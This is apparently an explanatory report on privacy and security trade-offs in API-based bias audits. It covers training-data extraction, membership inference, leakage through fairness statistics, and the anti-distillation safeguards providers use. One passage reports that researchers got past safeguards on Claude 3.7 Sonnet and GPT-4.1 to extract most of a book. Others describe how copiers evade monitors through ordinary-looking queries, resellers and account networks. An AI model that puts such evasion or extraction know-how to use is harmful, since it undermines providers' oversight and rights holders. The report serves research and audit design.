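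An outsider can also try membership inference without probabilities. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, gave a model the start of a document several times and measured how closely its continuations matched the real ending. This worked better than earlier methods that use only text, but it was less effective on newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o than on older ones.

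Such results are hard to interpret because outsiders rarely know what was in a commercial model's training data. A common test treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and articles from after 2023 as outside data. A method can score well by detecting differences in topic and period between the two sets. Hallinan and colleagues therefore also built a harder test from old and new versions of the same articles.

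### Recovering memorised text

In training-data extraction, the outsider gets the model to reproduce the training text itself. Researchers first did this with a large language model in 2021, and a later team recovered gigabytes of text from several models, including ChatGPT. According to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), models memorise more when they are larger and when text is repeated in the training data. Giving the model more of the surrounding text also extracts more of what it has memorised.

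The standard test takes a 100-token passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Shorter passages can mislead because a capable model may guess a predictable ending. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) propose also running every test on comparable text from outside the training data. They repeated an earlier procedure that had extracted a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky from Llama 2 13B, an open model. The procedure also produced a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

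To decide whether a passage is memorised, they calculate how likely the model is to produce it and compare that with N outside passages:

p = (1 + number of outside passages at least as likely) / (N + 1)

If a model assigns a passage a higher probability than each of 99 passages from outside its training data, p is 0.01, because an outside passage would rank first only one time in 100. Memorisation is then the better explanation. Cooper and colleagues tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on 10-token endings from Wikipedia. It completed 7.54% of those in its training data and about 1.84% of comparable ones that were not, so about 24% of the apparent recoveries were false positives.

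Memorised text can also be impossible to recover in practice. Llama 3.1 70B gave some 50-token passages from books very small probabilities that were still far higher than those for comparable text it had not trained on. A probability of 10⁻²⁰ was enough to show memorisation, but an outsider would need about 10²⁰ attempts to get the passage.

Some commercial models have reproduced much longer texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book and measured how much of the rest they could obtain, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Grok 3 produced 70.3%. The other two models refused until the researchers got around their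 safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then produced 95.8% of the book, and GPT-4.1 produced 4.0%.

Those figures are for one very well-known book. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model had memorised heavily, but most of their experiments still recovered 10% or less. They warned the companies in September 2025 and found in December that the method still worked on some of the systems.

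A customer who can train a model further may recover more. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that GPT-4o as normally served never repeated more than 26 words in a row from their 81 test books. They also found that three models given extra training reproduced up to 85–90% of some books that were not included in it. A bias auditor does not need to train the model, so the provider can leave that feature out of the auditor's account.

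We can learn more from these experiments about copyright than about job applicants. A model is much less likely to reproduce a person's CV, which may appear in the training data once, than a bestseller, which may appear many times. Rare texts are not always safe, though, since the early extractions included sensitive information.

### How much an API can hold back

Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, estimated how far a provider can reduce this risk. They measured how many attempts an ideal outsider would need to obtain a passage. At each step, a language model ranks every token that could come next. An outsider with full control over how the model picks tokens could make it choose evenly among the top few. If the correct token ranks fourth, the outsider can get it a quarter of the time. For a three-token passage whose tokens rank first, second and fourth, the chance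 of getting all three is

1 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8

so the outsider would need about eight attempts. Liu, Evans and Xiong counted a passage as extractable if it would take no more than 2³² attempts, or about 4.3 billion. They tested passages from books on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and on versions with further training. Some of that training taught the model to follow instructions, and some taught it not to repeat its training text.

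| Protection | Share of passages extractable |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Further training | 0.4% |
| Further training and API limits | 0.03% |

Out of 10,000 passages, that is a fall from 2,000 to 40 and then to three. The API limits here mainly cap how many of the most likely next tokens the API shows with their probabilities, not how many queries a customer can send. The calculation assumes that an outsider can boost a token only if the API lists it. Liu, Evans and Xiong suggest limiting or blocking suspicious sequences of queries as a separate measure.

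The 20% figure is a worst case. The calculation assumes an outsider who already has the whole passage, chooses the ideal settings for every token and can make billions of attempts, so nobody could use this method to read a fifth of a model's training books through an API. The researchers also simulated the limits on open models instead of testing a company's live service. The figures are more useful for comparing protections than for predicting how much text a real customer could obtain.

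### Small models trained on personal records

The hiring screener does not produce text, so an outsider cannot use it to reproduce passages from its training data. Membership inference is the more relevant risk for small models that companies and hospitals train on tables of personal records. The table may cover only a few hundred people, and small models take so little compute to train that the outsider can train many reference models.

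In *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, Preen and Smith (2025) tested this on decision trees and on two methods that combine many trees. They used six datasets, most of them medical, including one of 1,177 patients with heart failure and one of 583 people tested for liver disease. They tried about 73,600 combinations of dataset, method and settings. For each one, they trained models on ten random splits of the data and used 100 reference models to guess who was in the training set.

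At a low rate of false accusations, the method did significantly better than guessing in only 451 of these. This is weak evidence of a risk, because tests at the 5% level could produce more false alarms than that by chance. But when Preen and Smith compared the method's most and least confident guesses, the share of real training records almost always differed significantly between the two groups. An outsider could therefore list people who were more likely than others to be in the data, but could seldom be sure about any one of them.

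The tests deliberately favored the outsider, to estimate an upper limit on the risk. The risk depended heavily on how the developer built the model. Deeper trees and end points with fewer people made membership inference easier, generally without making the model more accurate. For one method and dataset, avoiding the riskiest settings lowered the highest AUC for membership inference by 0.13 and the best model's AUC by only 0.005.

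Preen and Smith compare these checks with rules that secure research facilities apply before they release statistics. For a simple formula, the facilities typically require at least ten more records than adjustable numbers. The screener has 21 such numbers, so the software company would need at least 31 past applicants, and it probably has thousands. For tables, the facilities set a minimum number of people per cell, and a developer could set a similar minimum for each end point of a tree. If the minimum were 20, the woman with the 11-year break would share her end point with at least 19 other people, and the model's answer would depend much less on her.

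### When a fairness statistic reveals someone's group

A bias audit can reveal personal information even if it publishes only the gap between two groups. In *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2023) studied companies where the model's developers aren't allowed to see people's race or sex. A separate compliance team holds that information, and the developers can ask the team how large a model's gap is on a test set. The developers know everything else about the people in the test set, including what the model decides for each person.

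Suppose the test set has 300 people from group A and 100 from group B, and the developers want to know which group a man called Daniel belongs to. They submit a model that selects Daniel and rejects everybody else. If he is in group A, the selection rates are 1/300 and zero, so the gap is 1/300, or about 0.0033 in favour of A. If he is in group B, the gap is 1/100, or 0.01 in favour of B. The developers can therefore learn his group from a single answer. Reporting only the size of the gap would not hide his group, because the two sizes differ.

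A model that selects one person out of 400 would look suspicious, but the developers can get the same information from two ordinary models. The first selects 150 people from group A and 40 from group B, and rejects Daniel. Its gap is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. The second makes the same decisions except that it selects Daniel:

- If he is in group A, the new gap is 151/300 − 40/100, or about 0.103.
- If he is in group B, the new gap is 150/300 − 41/100 = 0.09.

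Even if the compliance team rounds its answers to the nearest percentage point, the developers will see either 10% or 9%.

The developers could work out everybody's group in about 400 queries by repeating this for each person. They need far fewer when one group is small, because they only have to find its members, and each answer can give information about all of them at once. Hamman and colleagues tried this on a test set of 100 people, about a tenth of them Black and the rest White. They made slightly different versions of an income-prediction model, asked for each version's gap, and had everybody's race after 40 queries. The versions averaged 86% accuracy, so they would not have looked odd.

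Hamman and colleagues note that an outside auditor who knows people's groups can leak the same information to a provider that doesn't know them. The provider sees every test applicant because its own screener scores them. If the auditor tests each new version on the same 400 people and reports the exact gap every time, the provider can compare the reports. Instead of building a new version, it could just change its answer about Daniel.

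A single report reveals much less. If the provider learns only that 50% of group A and 40% of group B passed, it cannot tell which 40 of the 190 successful applicants belong to group B.

### Differential privacy

Hamman and colleagues' remedy is to add random noise to each gap before reporting it. They choose the amount of noise to satisfy differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's information can affect what others see. In this setting, it means that for any two test sets that differ only in one person's group, and for any possible report,

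P(report from the first set) ≤ e^ε × P(report from the second set)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If it is zero, the reports reveal nothing about anybody's group, but they are also useless for measuring the gap. Suppose the developers think there is a 50% chance that Daniel is in group B. With an ε of 0.1, the reports can raise that to at most 52%. With an ε of 1 the limit is 73%, and with an ε of 5 it is over 99%. The chosen ε covers all the reports together, so an auditor who answers 40 questions has to divide it among them.

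The noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of moving one person to the other group. In the set of 400, such a move can change the gap by at most about 1.3 percentage points. In a set where one group had only two members, it could change the gap by about 50 points. The simplest method always adds enough noise for the second case. Hamman and colleagues base the noise mainly on the actual test set, with a safeguard so that the amount of noise doesn't reveal anybody's group. By their formula, a single report on the 400 people with an ε of 1 would typically be off by about eight points, compared with 35 for the simplest method. An eight-point error could still hide most of the screener's ten-point gap.

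In the experiment with 100 people, an ε of 10 for all 40 reports reduced the developers' success at identifying people's race to 49%, which is no better than guessing. One of the paper's more impressive results, an average error below 0.001, used an ε of 100. That setting guarantees practically no privacy, because the definition allows one report to be about 10⁴³ times as likely as another. The developers' success rose to 67% at that setting.

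A developer can also add noise during training so that no single training record affects the finished model much. This directly limits membership inference, but it does not necessarily prevent a model from reciting text. If a model would complete a famous sentence correctly half the time without a particular training record, training on that record with a privacy setting (ε) of 1 could raise this to as much as 73%, according to a formula that Liu, Evans and Xiong use. When they trained a small language model on emails from the energy company Enron, adding noise reduced the share of text they could extract, but stricter settings brought only limited further reductions, especially for short passages.

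### The records an auditor sends

To test the screener on real applicants, the auditor has to send their details to the software company. An audit of 770 people would give the company 15,400 numbers, which it could keep unless the contract or the law prevented it. This matters little if the people had already applied through the screener, because the company would already have received their details, but more if they applied to an employer that uses different software or if the auditor got their records from a public body.

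Leaving out names may not be enough to hide people's identities. Karvonen and Marks changed the names on their real CVs, but someone's list of past employers and dates can still identify them. Biswas and colleagues propose spreading the audit over many organisations. This keeps each organisation's files from the others, but the provider still receives every case. Encrypted auditing can protect both sides' data, but it requires more cooperation from the provider.

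The auditor can withhold applicants' race or sex, since the screener uses neither. But if the auditor submits all 385 applications from group A and then all 385 from group B, the order reveals everyone's group. Submitting them in random order prevents this and has no downside.

Sending the test cases also lets the company adjust the screener to do well on those applicants, so an auditor who reuses the cases next year may measure how well the company prepared for the test.

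### What an audit adds to ordinary use

Any customer can try to recover training text from a hosted language model, but a bias audit is a poor way to do it. Answers limited to "yes" or "no" are too short to contain a memorised passage. Written explanations could contain one, but a question about a job applicant is unlikely to make a model reproduce somebody's emails.

With a small model, an auditor could in principle check whether someone was in the training data, but only by submitting that person's real record, so tests that use invented applicants don't allow it. As with copying the weights, the audit adds this risk mainly when the auditor gets scores and customers see only labels.

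Unlike the risks to people in the training data, the risks to people in the audit set arise only when there is an audit. In ordinary use, nobody calculates a gap from hidden group labels or sends the provider records from elsewhere to test its model. An ordinary bias audit therefore adds more risk for the people it tests than for those in the training data. If the auditor wants to know whether the screener treats two similar people differently, using invented applicants removes nearly all of this risk. But to measure the ten-point gap between real groups, the auditor needs real people's records, which must be protected from the provider as well as from the public.

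## Safeguards on the interface and what they cost the audit

A provider can reduce what its answers reveal by returning less detail, accepting fewer queries, checking who is asking, or altering the answers. Some of these safeguards barely affect a bias test, but others hinder an auditor more than they hinder someone copying the model.

### Labels instead of scores

The simplest protection for a small model is to return labels without scores. Anyone can solve for the hiring screener's 21 weights from 21 exact scores. With only labels, they need several hundred queries to build a close copy and can never recover the scale of the weights. Measuring the selection-rate gap requires only labels, so the 770-query audit still works.

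Returning labels instead of exact scores weakens matched-pair tests more. Suppose the version of the screener that receives each applicant's group deducts one point from everyone in group B. With exact scores, the auditor sees the penalty in the first pair. With labels, the two applicants get different results only if the group A applicant scores at least 60 but less than 61, so that the deduction puts the group B applicant below the cut-off. If scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 15, that happens in about 2.7% of pairs, and the auditor needs about 300 pairs for an 80% chance of finding at least six with different labels. A five-point penalty would take about 60 pairs.

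The company could also give scores to the auditor and only labels to customers. Protecting its formula would then depend on the auditor keeping the scores secure, but it is easier to enforce a contract with one auditor than with hundreds of employers.

### Rounding and noise

Rounding scores does little to protect a model this simple. If the company rounds to the nearest ten points, each score is off by up to five points, but the errors go in both directions and mostly cancel out when someone fits a formula to 770 scores. With the same spread of scores, the fitted formula would typically be off by about half a point and would give a different result from the screener for about one applicant in 100. The auditor would need only about 4% more applicants to compare the groups' average scores with the same precision.

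Adding noise to labels means flipping some of them at random. If the company flips 10%, group A's measured selection rate stays at 50%, because as many selections become rejections as the reverse. Group B's rises:

0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.42

The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08. In general, flipping a share f of the labels multiplies the gap by 1 − 2f. The usual sample-size formula then gives

n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2436) / 0.0064 ≈ 605

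so the auditor needs 605 applicants per group instead of 385, or 1,210 queries in total. More flipping quickly makes the audit impractical:

| Labels flipped | Measured gap | Measured ratio | Applicants needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.80 | 385 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.84 | 605 |
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.88 | 1,080 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 0.92 | 2,445 |

If the company discloses the flip rate, f, the auditor can divide the measured gap by 1 − 2f to recover the true gap. The auditor still needs the larger sample, because dividing also magnifies the random error. An auditor who doesn't know about the flipping will report too small a gap and a ratio that clears the four-fifths threshold.

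Noise does more harm to matched-pair tests, because it produces different answers within some pairs that would otherwise get the same answer. In the earlier example, where 10% of pairs favoured group A and none favoured group B, 80 pairs were enough. With 10% of labels flipped, about 16% of pairs favour group A and 8% favour group B, and the auditor needs about 300 pairs.

Someone copying the screener can tolerate this much noise fairly well, because a formula with only 21 numbers can't fit hundreds of random mistakes. If the company draws fresh noise for each query, the copier can also submit the same applicant five times and take the majority answer, which will be wrong less than 1% of the time. The company can prevent this by always giving the same answer for the same applicant.

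No employer would rent a screener if the company deliberately flipped the labels of one applicant in ten, so the company could flip labels only for selected accounts. An auditor with such an account would not be testing the screener that employers use on real applicants. Adding the noise to the published result instead, as in differential privacy, avoids this problem.

### Query limits

If the screener returns exact scores, the company would have to limit each customer to 20 queries to protect the formula. An auditor under that limit could test only ten applicants per group and reliably detect only gaps of nearly 50 percentage points or more. Even with 100 queries, the smallest detectable gap would be about 26 points.

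For language models, the best evidence on query limits comes from an October benchmark of six copying methods and ten defences, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the answers of a larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, and varied the number of queries for four of the methods. Increasing the queries from 100 to 10,000 lowered the copy's average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning for three methods, and raised it by only 0.6 points for the fourth.

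This doesn't show that 100 queries are enough to copy everything useful. The small model was already capable, and the results don't include its score before the copying, so it may have learned little from any of these budgets. Real campaigns are also much larger. The three that Anthropic reported in February totaled over 16 million exchanges, 1,600 times the largest budget in the benchmark.

Those campaigns also show why a query limit on each account is a weak safeguard. By Anthropic's count, the three companies spread their exchanges over about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A limit low enough to stop the average account would also stop a 770-query audit, and the copiers could open more accounts to get around it.

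### Identity checks

Identity checks make it harder for one customer to open thousands of accounts. In response to the three campaigns, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational and research accounts, which independent auditors are likely to use. A university team can probably pass such a check after some delay, but a journalist or a rejected applicant may find it harder.

Determined copiers have ways around these checks. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of resellers called "transfer stations", and teams of developers who share premium subscriptions bought in bulk. When a provider blocks one route, the copiers' software automatically switches to another. A provider that checks a reseller's identity still doesn't know who the reseller's customers are.

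The company that makes the hiring screener sells only to employers, so it already knows its customers. Identity checks would add little, since a rival could borrow an employer's account just as an auditor could.

With identity checks, the provider knows who is asking and can more easily treat an auditor differently from other users, although the checks themselves don't change the answers.

### Traffic monitoring

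Providers also check queries for signs that someone is copying the model. Liu and colleagues tested three detectors that convert each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They set each detector's alarm threshold using 800 ordinary queries, then used it to classify new queries in batches of 50. They tested the detectors on two copying methods. One expands three starting questions into 498 questions built from templates and 499 follow-ups. The other draws from a pool in which 80% of the questions came from real conversations with chatbots.

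| Detector | Template-based copying caught | Ordinary-looking copying caught | False alarms on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 100% | 0% | 0 of 4 batches |
| SEAT | 100% | 5% | 0 of 4 batches |
| PRADA | 0% | 5% | 1 of 4 batches |

Two of the detectors therefore work perfectly against a copier who uses templates but hardly at all against one who asks ordinary questions. The false-alarm figures mean very little, because a detector that raises no alarm in four harmless batches could still have an actual false-alarm rate as high as 53%, which no provider could accept.

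Besides the wording of queries, companies can use other signals, such as links between accounts. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI has closed thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, shutting down whole networks at once. If a company closes an auditor's accounts by mistake, the test ends, but the auditor will notice this more easily than altered answers.

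### Hidden reasoning

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested what happens when a provider removes a language model's written reasoning from its answers. An open model, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts on maths, coding and general tasks. Jiang then applied one of nine protections to the answers and trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the result.

One protection removes the working from answers, which might reduce a maths solution to just "42". It cut the smaller model's score on a maths test from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not lower its coding score, probably because a finished program contains most of the reasoning behind it. None of the other eight protections lowered any score by more than 7%.

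The experiment is limited to two Qwen models and a simulated copier that trained on every answer exactly as it arrived. Jiang reasonably argues that a protection that fails against such a naive copier will also fail against a better one. But a protection that works against it may not stop a more careful copier, which could, for example, have another model write out the missing steps. Part of the fall in maths may also have come from training a capable model to answer without showing its working, rather than from anything it failed to learn.

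OpenAI has made its models' hidden reasoning harder to extract. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that extraction attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. Filters now check for reasoning in what the model sends to outside tools, and if a user edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed it. 新智元 reports that the attackers in this test were six AI models, so the 0.2% covers only the tricks they came up with. The operators of the campaign that OpenAI disrupted this summer also relied on manipulating the model, and people may find manipulations that the six models did not.

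Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence from real traffic suggests that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the reduction is in the rate at which distillers extract reasoning tokens.

That is a big reduction, but it measures the amount of material taken, not how much worse the copies are. In Jiang's experiment, removing the reasoning reduced performance in maths but not in coding, so a 99% cut in reasoning might not reduce copied ability by 99%. Anthropic can also count only the copying it detects, so if some distillers disguised themselves better, their copying would continue but no longer appear in the figures.

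A bias test mostly does not need the model's reasoning, because selection rates depend only on the model's decisions. Without the reasoning, an auditor can still measure a gap in those rates but loses some clues to its cause. O'Shei objects that users need the reasoning to notice when an automated process is going wrong. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring test, though, Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning did not reveal its bias.

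### Altered answers

A provider can change its answers, rather than withhold material, so that a copier learns less from them. Jiang tried having another model paraphrase every answer. At the strongest setting, the copy scored 69.4% in maths, slightly higher than with no protection. Replacing up to 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones lowered the copy's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its maths and coding scores stayed within about 3% of their original level.

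Liu and colleagues tested three more sophisticated methods, which steer the model's wording or rewrite its answers to make them less useful for training. They tried each against three of the six ways of copying, using a different pair of models from the Qwen family. The largest effect was to lower the copy's average test score from 63.3% to 59.8%. In two of the nine combinations, the copy did slightly better with the protection than without it. The tests used only one pair of models and 1,000 queries, so a larger copying attempt might give different results.

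The evidence for altering answers is therefore weak, although the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend doing it subtly to suspected distillers.

The same treatment would ruin a bias audit. In Jiang's test, a copy was hardly worse when 30% of the answers were wrong. If 30% of the screener's labels were wrong, an auditor would measure its ten-point gap as four points. A copier can still learn from the 70% of answers that are right, but the auditor calculates an average, in which each wrong answer cancels a right one.

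### Watermarks

A watermark may help to prove that a model was copied, though it doesn't prevent the copying. The provider uses a secret key to shift the model's word choices too slightly for a reader to notice. If someone trains another model on enough of the model's output, the new model may show the same pattern, and the provider can test for it.

None of the three watermarks that Liu and colleagues tested did this reliably. The test for one of them, Radioactivity, gave almost the same result for a copy trained on watermarked answers as for one trained on answers with no watermark. For the watermarked copy, made with template-based queries, the probability of seeing such a strong pattern by chance was about one in 40 million, but the pattern must have come from something other than the watermark. A company that relied on this test could accuse a competitor on worthless evidence. The copies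 were trained on only 1,000 answers, which may be too few for a watermark to carry over. The millions of answers in a real campaign might leave a clearer trace.

A copier can also try to remove a watermark. In one experiment, translating the answers into French and back brought Radioactivity's already weak signal closer to the level without a watermark, but it also lowered the copy's average test score from 58.1% to 48.6%.

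The benchmark's tenth defence, DuFFin, needs no watermark. It tests a suspect model on 508 multiple-choice questions and counts how often the answers match the original model's. With three copies and four non-copies, it ranked the copy above the non-copy in only two of the 12 pairs, which is worse than guessing. The closest match was a non-copy from the same developer and model family as the original, so its high agreement is not surprising.

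Watermarks usually have little effect on a bias test. An explanation of several hundred words can carry a watermark without any change to the decision, and a bare "yes" or "no" has almost no room for one. But if the watermark changes the odds of the "yes" or "no" itself, it could flip some answers or shift every group's selection rate, so an auditor should ask whether the provider watermarks short answers.

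### When an audit looks like copying

According to Anthropic, distillation tends to involve a massive volume of queries about a narrow ability, highly repetitive prompts, and content that makes valuable training data. A bias audit shares the first two traits. In the race test in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, each model received the same yes-or-no question 48,048 times. The NSA, CISA and FBI also warn of new accounts that immediately go to maximum usage, and an account that a researcher opens for a single study fits that description. Jiang even says that a provider cannot distinguish a distillation query from a legitimate one.

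In the October benchmark, MMD and SEAT caught queries built from templates and missed ordinary-looking ones. A copier can switch to ordinary-looking questions, but an auditor using matched pairs has to send prompts that are almost identical. Monitoring of this kind may therefore catch honest auditors more often than careful copiers. This is an inference, because the benchmark did not include any audits.

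If the provider also follows the agencies' advice on altering answers, its copy protection could unintentionally spoil an audit. Suppose the monitoring flags the auditor's account and the system then changes 10% of its answers at random. The auditor measures a gap of eight points instead of ten and has no reason to suspect a problem. Random changes always pull the measured gap towards zero, which makes the model look fairer. The practice would also give a dishonest provider an excuse for any mismatch an auditor found.

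The provider could solve this by exempting known auditors from these safeguards, but it would then know which accounts belong to auditors and could give them better answers. The auditor would lose the best protection against such manipulation, which is to look like any other customer.

An auditor can reduce both risks by running the full audit from the exempt account and submitting 20 of the same applicants from an ordinary customer's account, too few to attract attention. If the provider flips 10% of the labels it returns to one account, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 answers will differ between the accounts. The check is much weaker against a provider that changes only a handful of carefully chosen answers.

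Spreading the audit over many organisations, as Biswas and colleagues suggest, could backfire, because dozens of accounts sending similar questions about job applicants may look like the coordinated networks that OpenAI shuts down.

Providers could also base the exemption on the type of output. Nobody can rebuild a chatbot from "yes" or "no" answers about job applicants, so a language-model provider could leave one-word answers unaltered for all customers. This would protect most hiring audits without requiring the provider to identify auditors. The rule would not suit the screener, because its labels are enough to copy it.

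### Cross-group queries

In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, published in September, Ayoub Ajarra and Debabrota Basu propose another approach, called cross-group queries. The auditor submits one applicant from each group and learns how the model's treatment of them compares, but not its decision on each one.

In a simple version with two groups, the answer might be "A favoured", "B favoured" or "no difference". If the auditor draws the applicants at random, the screener selects only the group A applicant in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of pairs, and only the group B applicant in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The difference, 0.10, equals the selection-rate gap, and estimating it takes the same 385 applicants per group as before. The auditor can't tell whether "no difference" means both applicants passed or both failed.

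The comparisons do not determine the four-fifths ratio, however. Selection rates of 60% and 50% would also give 30% and 20%, but their ratio is 0.83 instead of 0.8. An auditor who needs the ratio would have to ask for one more figure, such as the overall selection rate.

Ajarra and Basu designed a method called ALeBi that uses earlier answers to choose each new comparison. It looks for the largest gap between any two groups, records which group the model favours, and identifies the kinds of applicant for whom the gap is widest. The number of queries needed for its guarantee grows at most in inverse proportion to the margin of error, so reducing the margin from ten points to one takes about ten times as many queries, compared with 100 times for random sampling. The guarantee assumes that the auditor knows everyone's group, has a pool of cases from the right population, and knows a family of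 models that contains the provider's. The number of queries also grows with the flexibility of that family, so the guarantee may be of little use for a large neural network.

The main result is that, in the experiments, the auditor could estimate the gap accurately without identifying the model, since several different models still fitted every answer. Ajarra and Basu also prove that choosing a limited set of comparisons that would single out the right model is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

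This protects the model less than it may seem to, because the proof covers only the worst case for someone who wants to identify the model exactly with few queries. Several models can fit the same answers and agree on 99% of applicants, and any of them would then serve a copier well. Choosing the smallest set of ordinary yes-or-no tests that separates every candidate is also NP-complete, yet people have copied simple models anyway.

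A copier who can choose the pairs can easily get around the simple three-answer version. After an answer of "A favoured", the copier knows that the screener selected that group A applicant. The copier can then pair the same applicant with each group B applicant in turn and learn the decision on each one, because "no difference" means that the screener selected both. To prevent this, the provider would have to let a neutral party draw the pairs, or return only the totals of 30% and 20%.

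Ajarra and Basu also consider a provider that watches the auditor's estimate and falsifies comparisons once the model begins to look unfair. A modified version of ALeBi still works if the chance of falsifying any comparison stays below one half, though it needs extra queries. A provider that falsified most of its answers could defeat it. The approach also requires the provider to build a special interface, which shows the provider who is running an audit.

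### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Loss it limits | How well it works | Cost to a bias test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels instead of scores | Recovery of exact weights | Well for exact weights, poorly for the decisions of a simple model | None for selection rates; small penalties take many more pairs to find |
| Rounding scores | Recovery of exact weights | Poorly for a simple formula | Very small |
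| Flipping 10% of labels | Copying of decisions | Slows it slightly | Gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08; 57% more applicants |
| Query limits | Large-scale distillation | Poorly when copiers have thousands of accounts | Small gaps become undetectable |
| Identity checks | Distillation through fake accounts | Partly; resellers get round them | Delays auditors and identifies them |
| Traffic monitoring | Distillation | Two of three detectors caught all template-based queries; none caught more than 5% of ordinary-looking ones (Liu and colleagues) | May flag or block the auditor |
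| Hidden reasoning | Distillation of reasoning skills | Maths fell from 67.8% to 31.4%, coding did not fall (Jiang); 90–99% less data harvested (Anthropic) | Little for measuring a gap, more for explaining it |
| Altered answers | Distillation | Average score fell by 3.5 points at most (Liu and colleagues) | Severe if the provider mistakes the auditor for a copier |
| Watermarks | Undetected copying | No reliable signal in tests (Liu and colleagues) | Usually none |
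| Cross-group queries | Recovery of the model through an audit | Several models still fit the answers (Ajarra and Basu); weak if a copier can choose the pairs | Gap but no ratio; needs a special interface |

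## When output tests are not enough

An auditor with enough genuine outputs from the hiring screener can establish that it selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B. Auditors disagree about whether an audit must establish anything more, and therefore about whether black-box access is sufficient.

### The case for and against output testing

Casper and colleagues list five limits of black-box audits. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators and writes the blog mathbabe, responded to each in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024).

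| Limit, according to Casper and colleagues | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| Auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter | Her audits use all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated real people |
| Auditors cannot study the parts of a system separately | True, but an audit has to find out whether something is going wrong, not where |
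| A system can pass simple tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a varied set of tests |
| Explanations worked out from outputs are often unreliable | True, because explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense |
| Output tests give little help in fixing a problem | True, but that is an engineer's job, and an auditor who did it would have a conflict of interest |

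O'Neil accepts that three of the five limits exist but denies that they matter to an auditor. Her reply about inputs is weaker as a defence of testing through an API, because it relies on historical data that an API does not provide. Companies give her the records, or a regulator makes them do so. Someone with only an account on the screener could submit invented applicants but could not see how it had treated past ones. Records of past decisions are outside-the-box material, so O'Neil is defending wider access than an API gives.

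Casper and colleagues also argue that no finite number of queries can rule out a failure without further assumptions, and that looking inside a model sometimes provides better evidence. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter users by echoing their politics. If nobody can tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to treat the two differently. An auditor could similarly check a hiring model's activations for an applicant's race. However, this test gives a clear answer only when it finds nothing, because a model that represents race does not necessarily use it to make decisions. Karvonen and Marks did find directions for race and sex in the open models they edited.

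O'Neil's condition that a system must pass *consistently* is hard for a language model to meet, since Karvonen and Marks found that a more realistic prompt can greatly widen the gap between groups. The screener can meet it more easily because it has no prompt. Even without access to the weights, a varied set of tests that included matched pairs would catch a screener that penalises group B but selects both groups at equal rates.

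Her claim that explanations are nonsense is too strong for a model this simple. Suppose scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and average 60 in group A and 56.2 in group B. A cut-off of 60 then selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B. If the screener deducts one point for each month since the last job, and group B's applicants have been out of work for three months longer on average, that deduction accounts for 3 of the 3.8 points between the groups' averages. An auditor can calculate this from the weights, or from exact scores. Casper and colleagues also point out that someone harmed by an automated decision in the EU may have a right to an explanation.

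How to fix a gap can matter to a court as well as to engineers, because a US disparate-impact claim can depend on whether a fairer model would have performed equally well. Nobody can find that out by querying the existing model, and Upstart's monitor needed inside access to look for a fairer one.

### What each kind of access can prove

Cen and Alur compare the evidence an auditor can get from different parts of a system. Training data provides clues, but the same data can produce many different models, depending on how the developer trains them. Two screeners trained on the same past applicants could be equally accurate and still have different selection-rate gaps.

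A model's training procedure includes the goal its developer sets. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made Facebook justify the weighting. Such an audit could not have measured the effect on what people saw. Companies also guard their training procedures, which may be their most valuable intellectual property.

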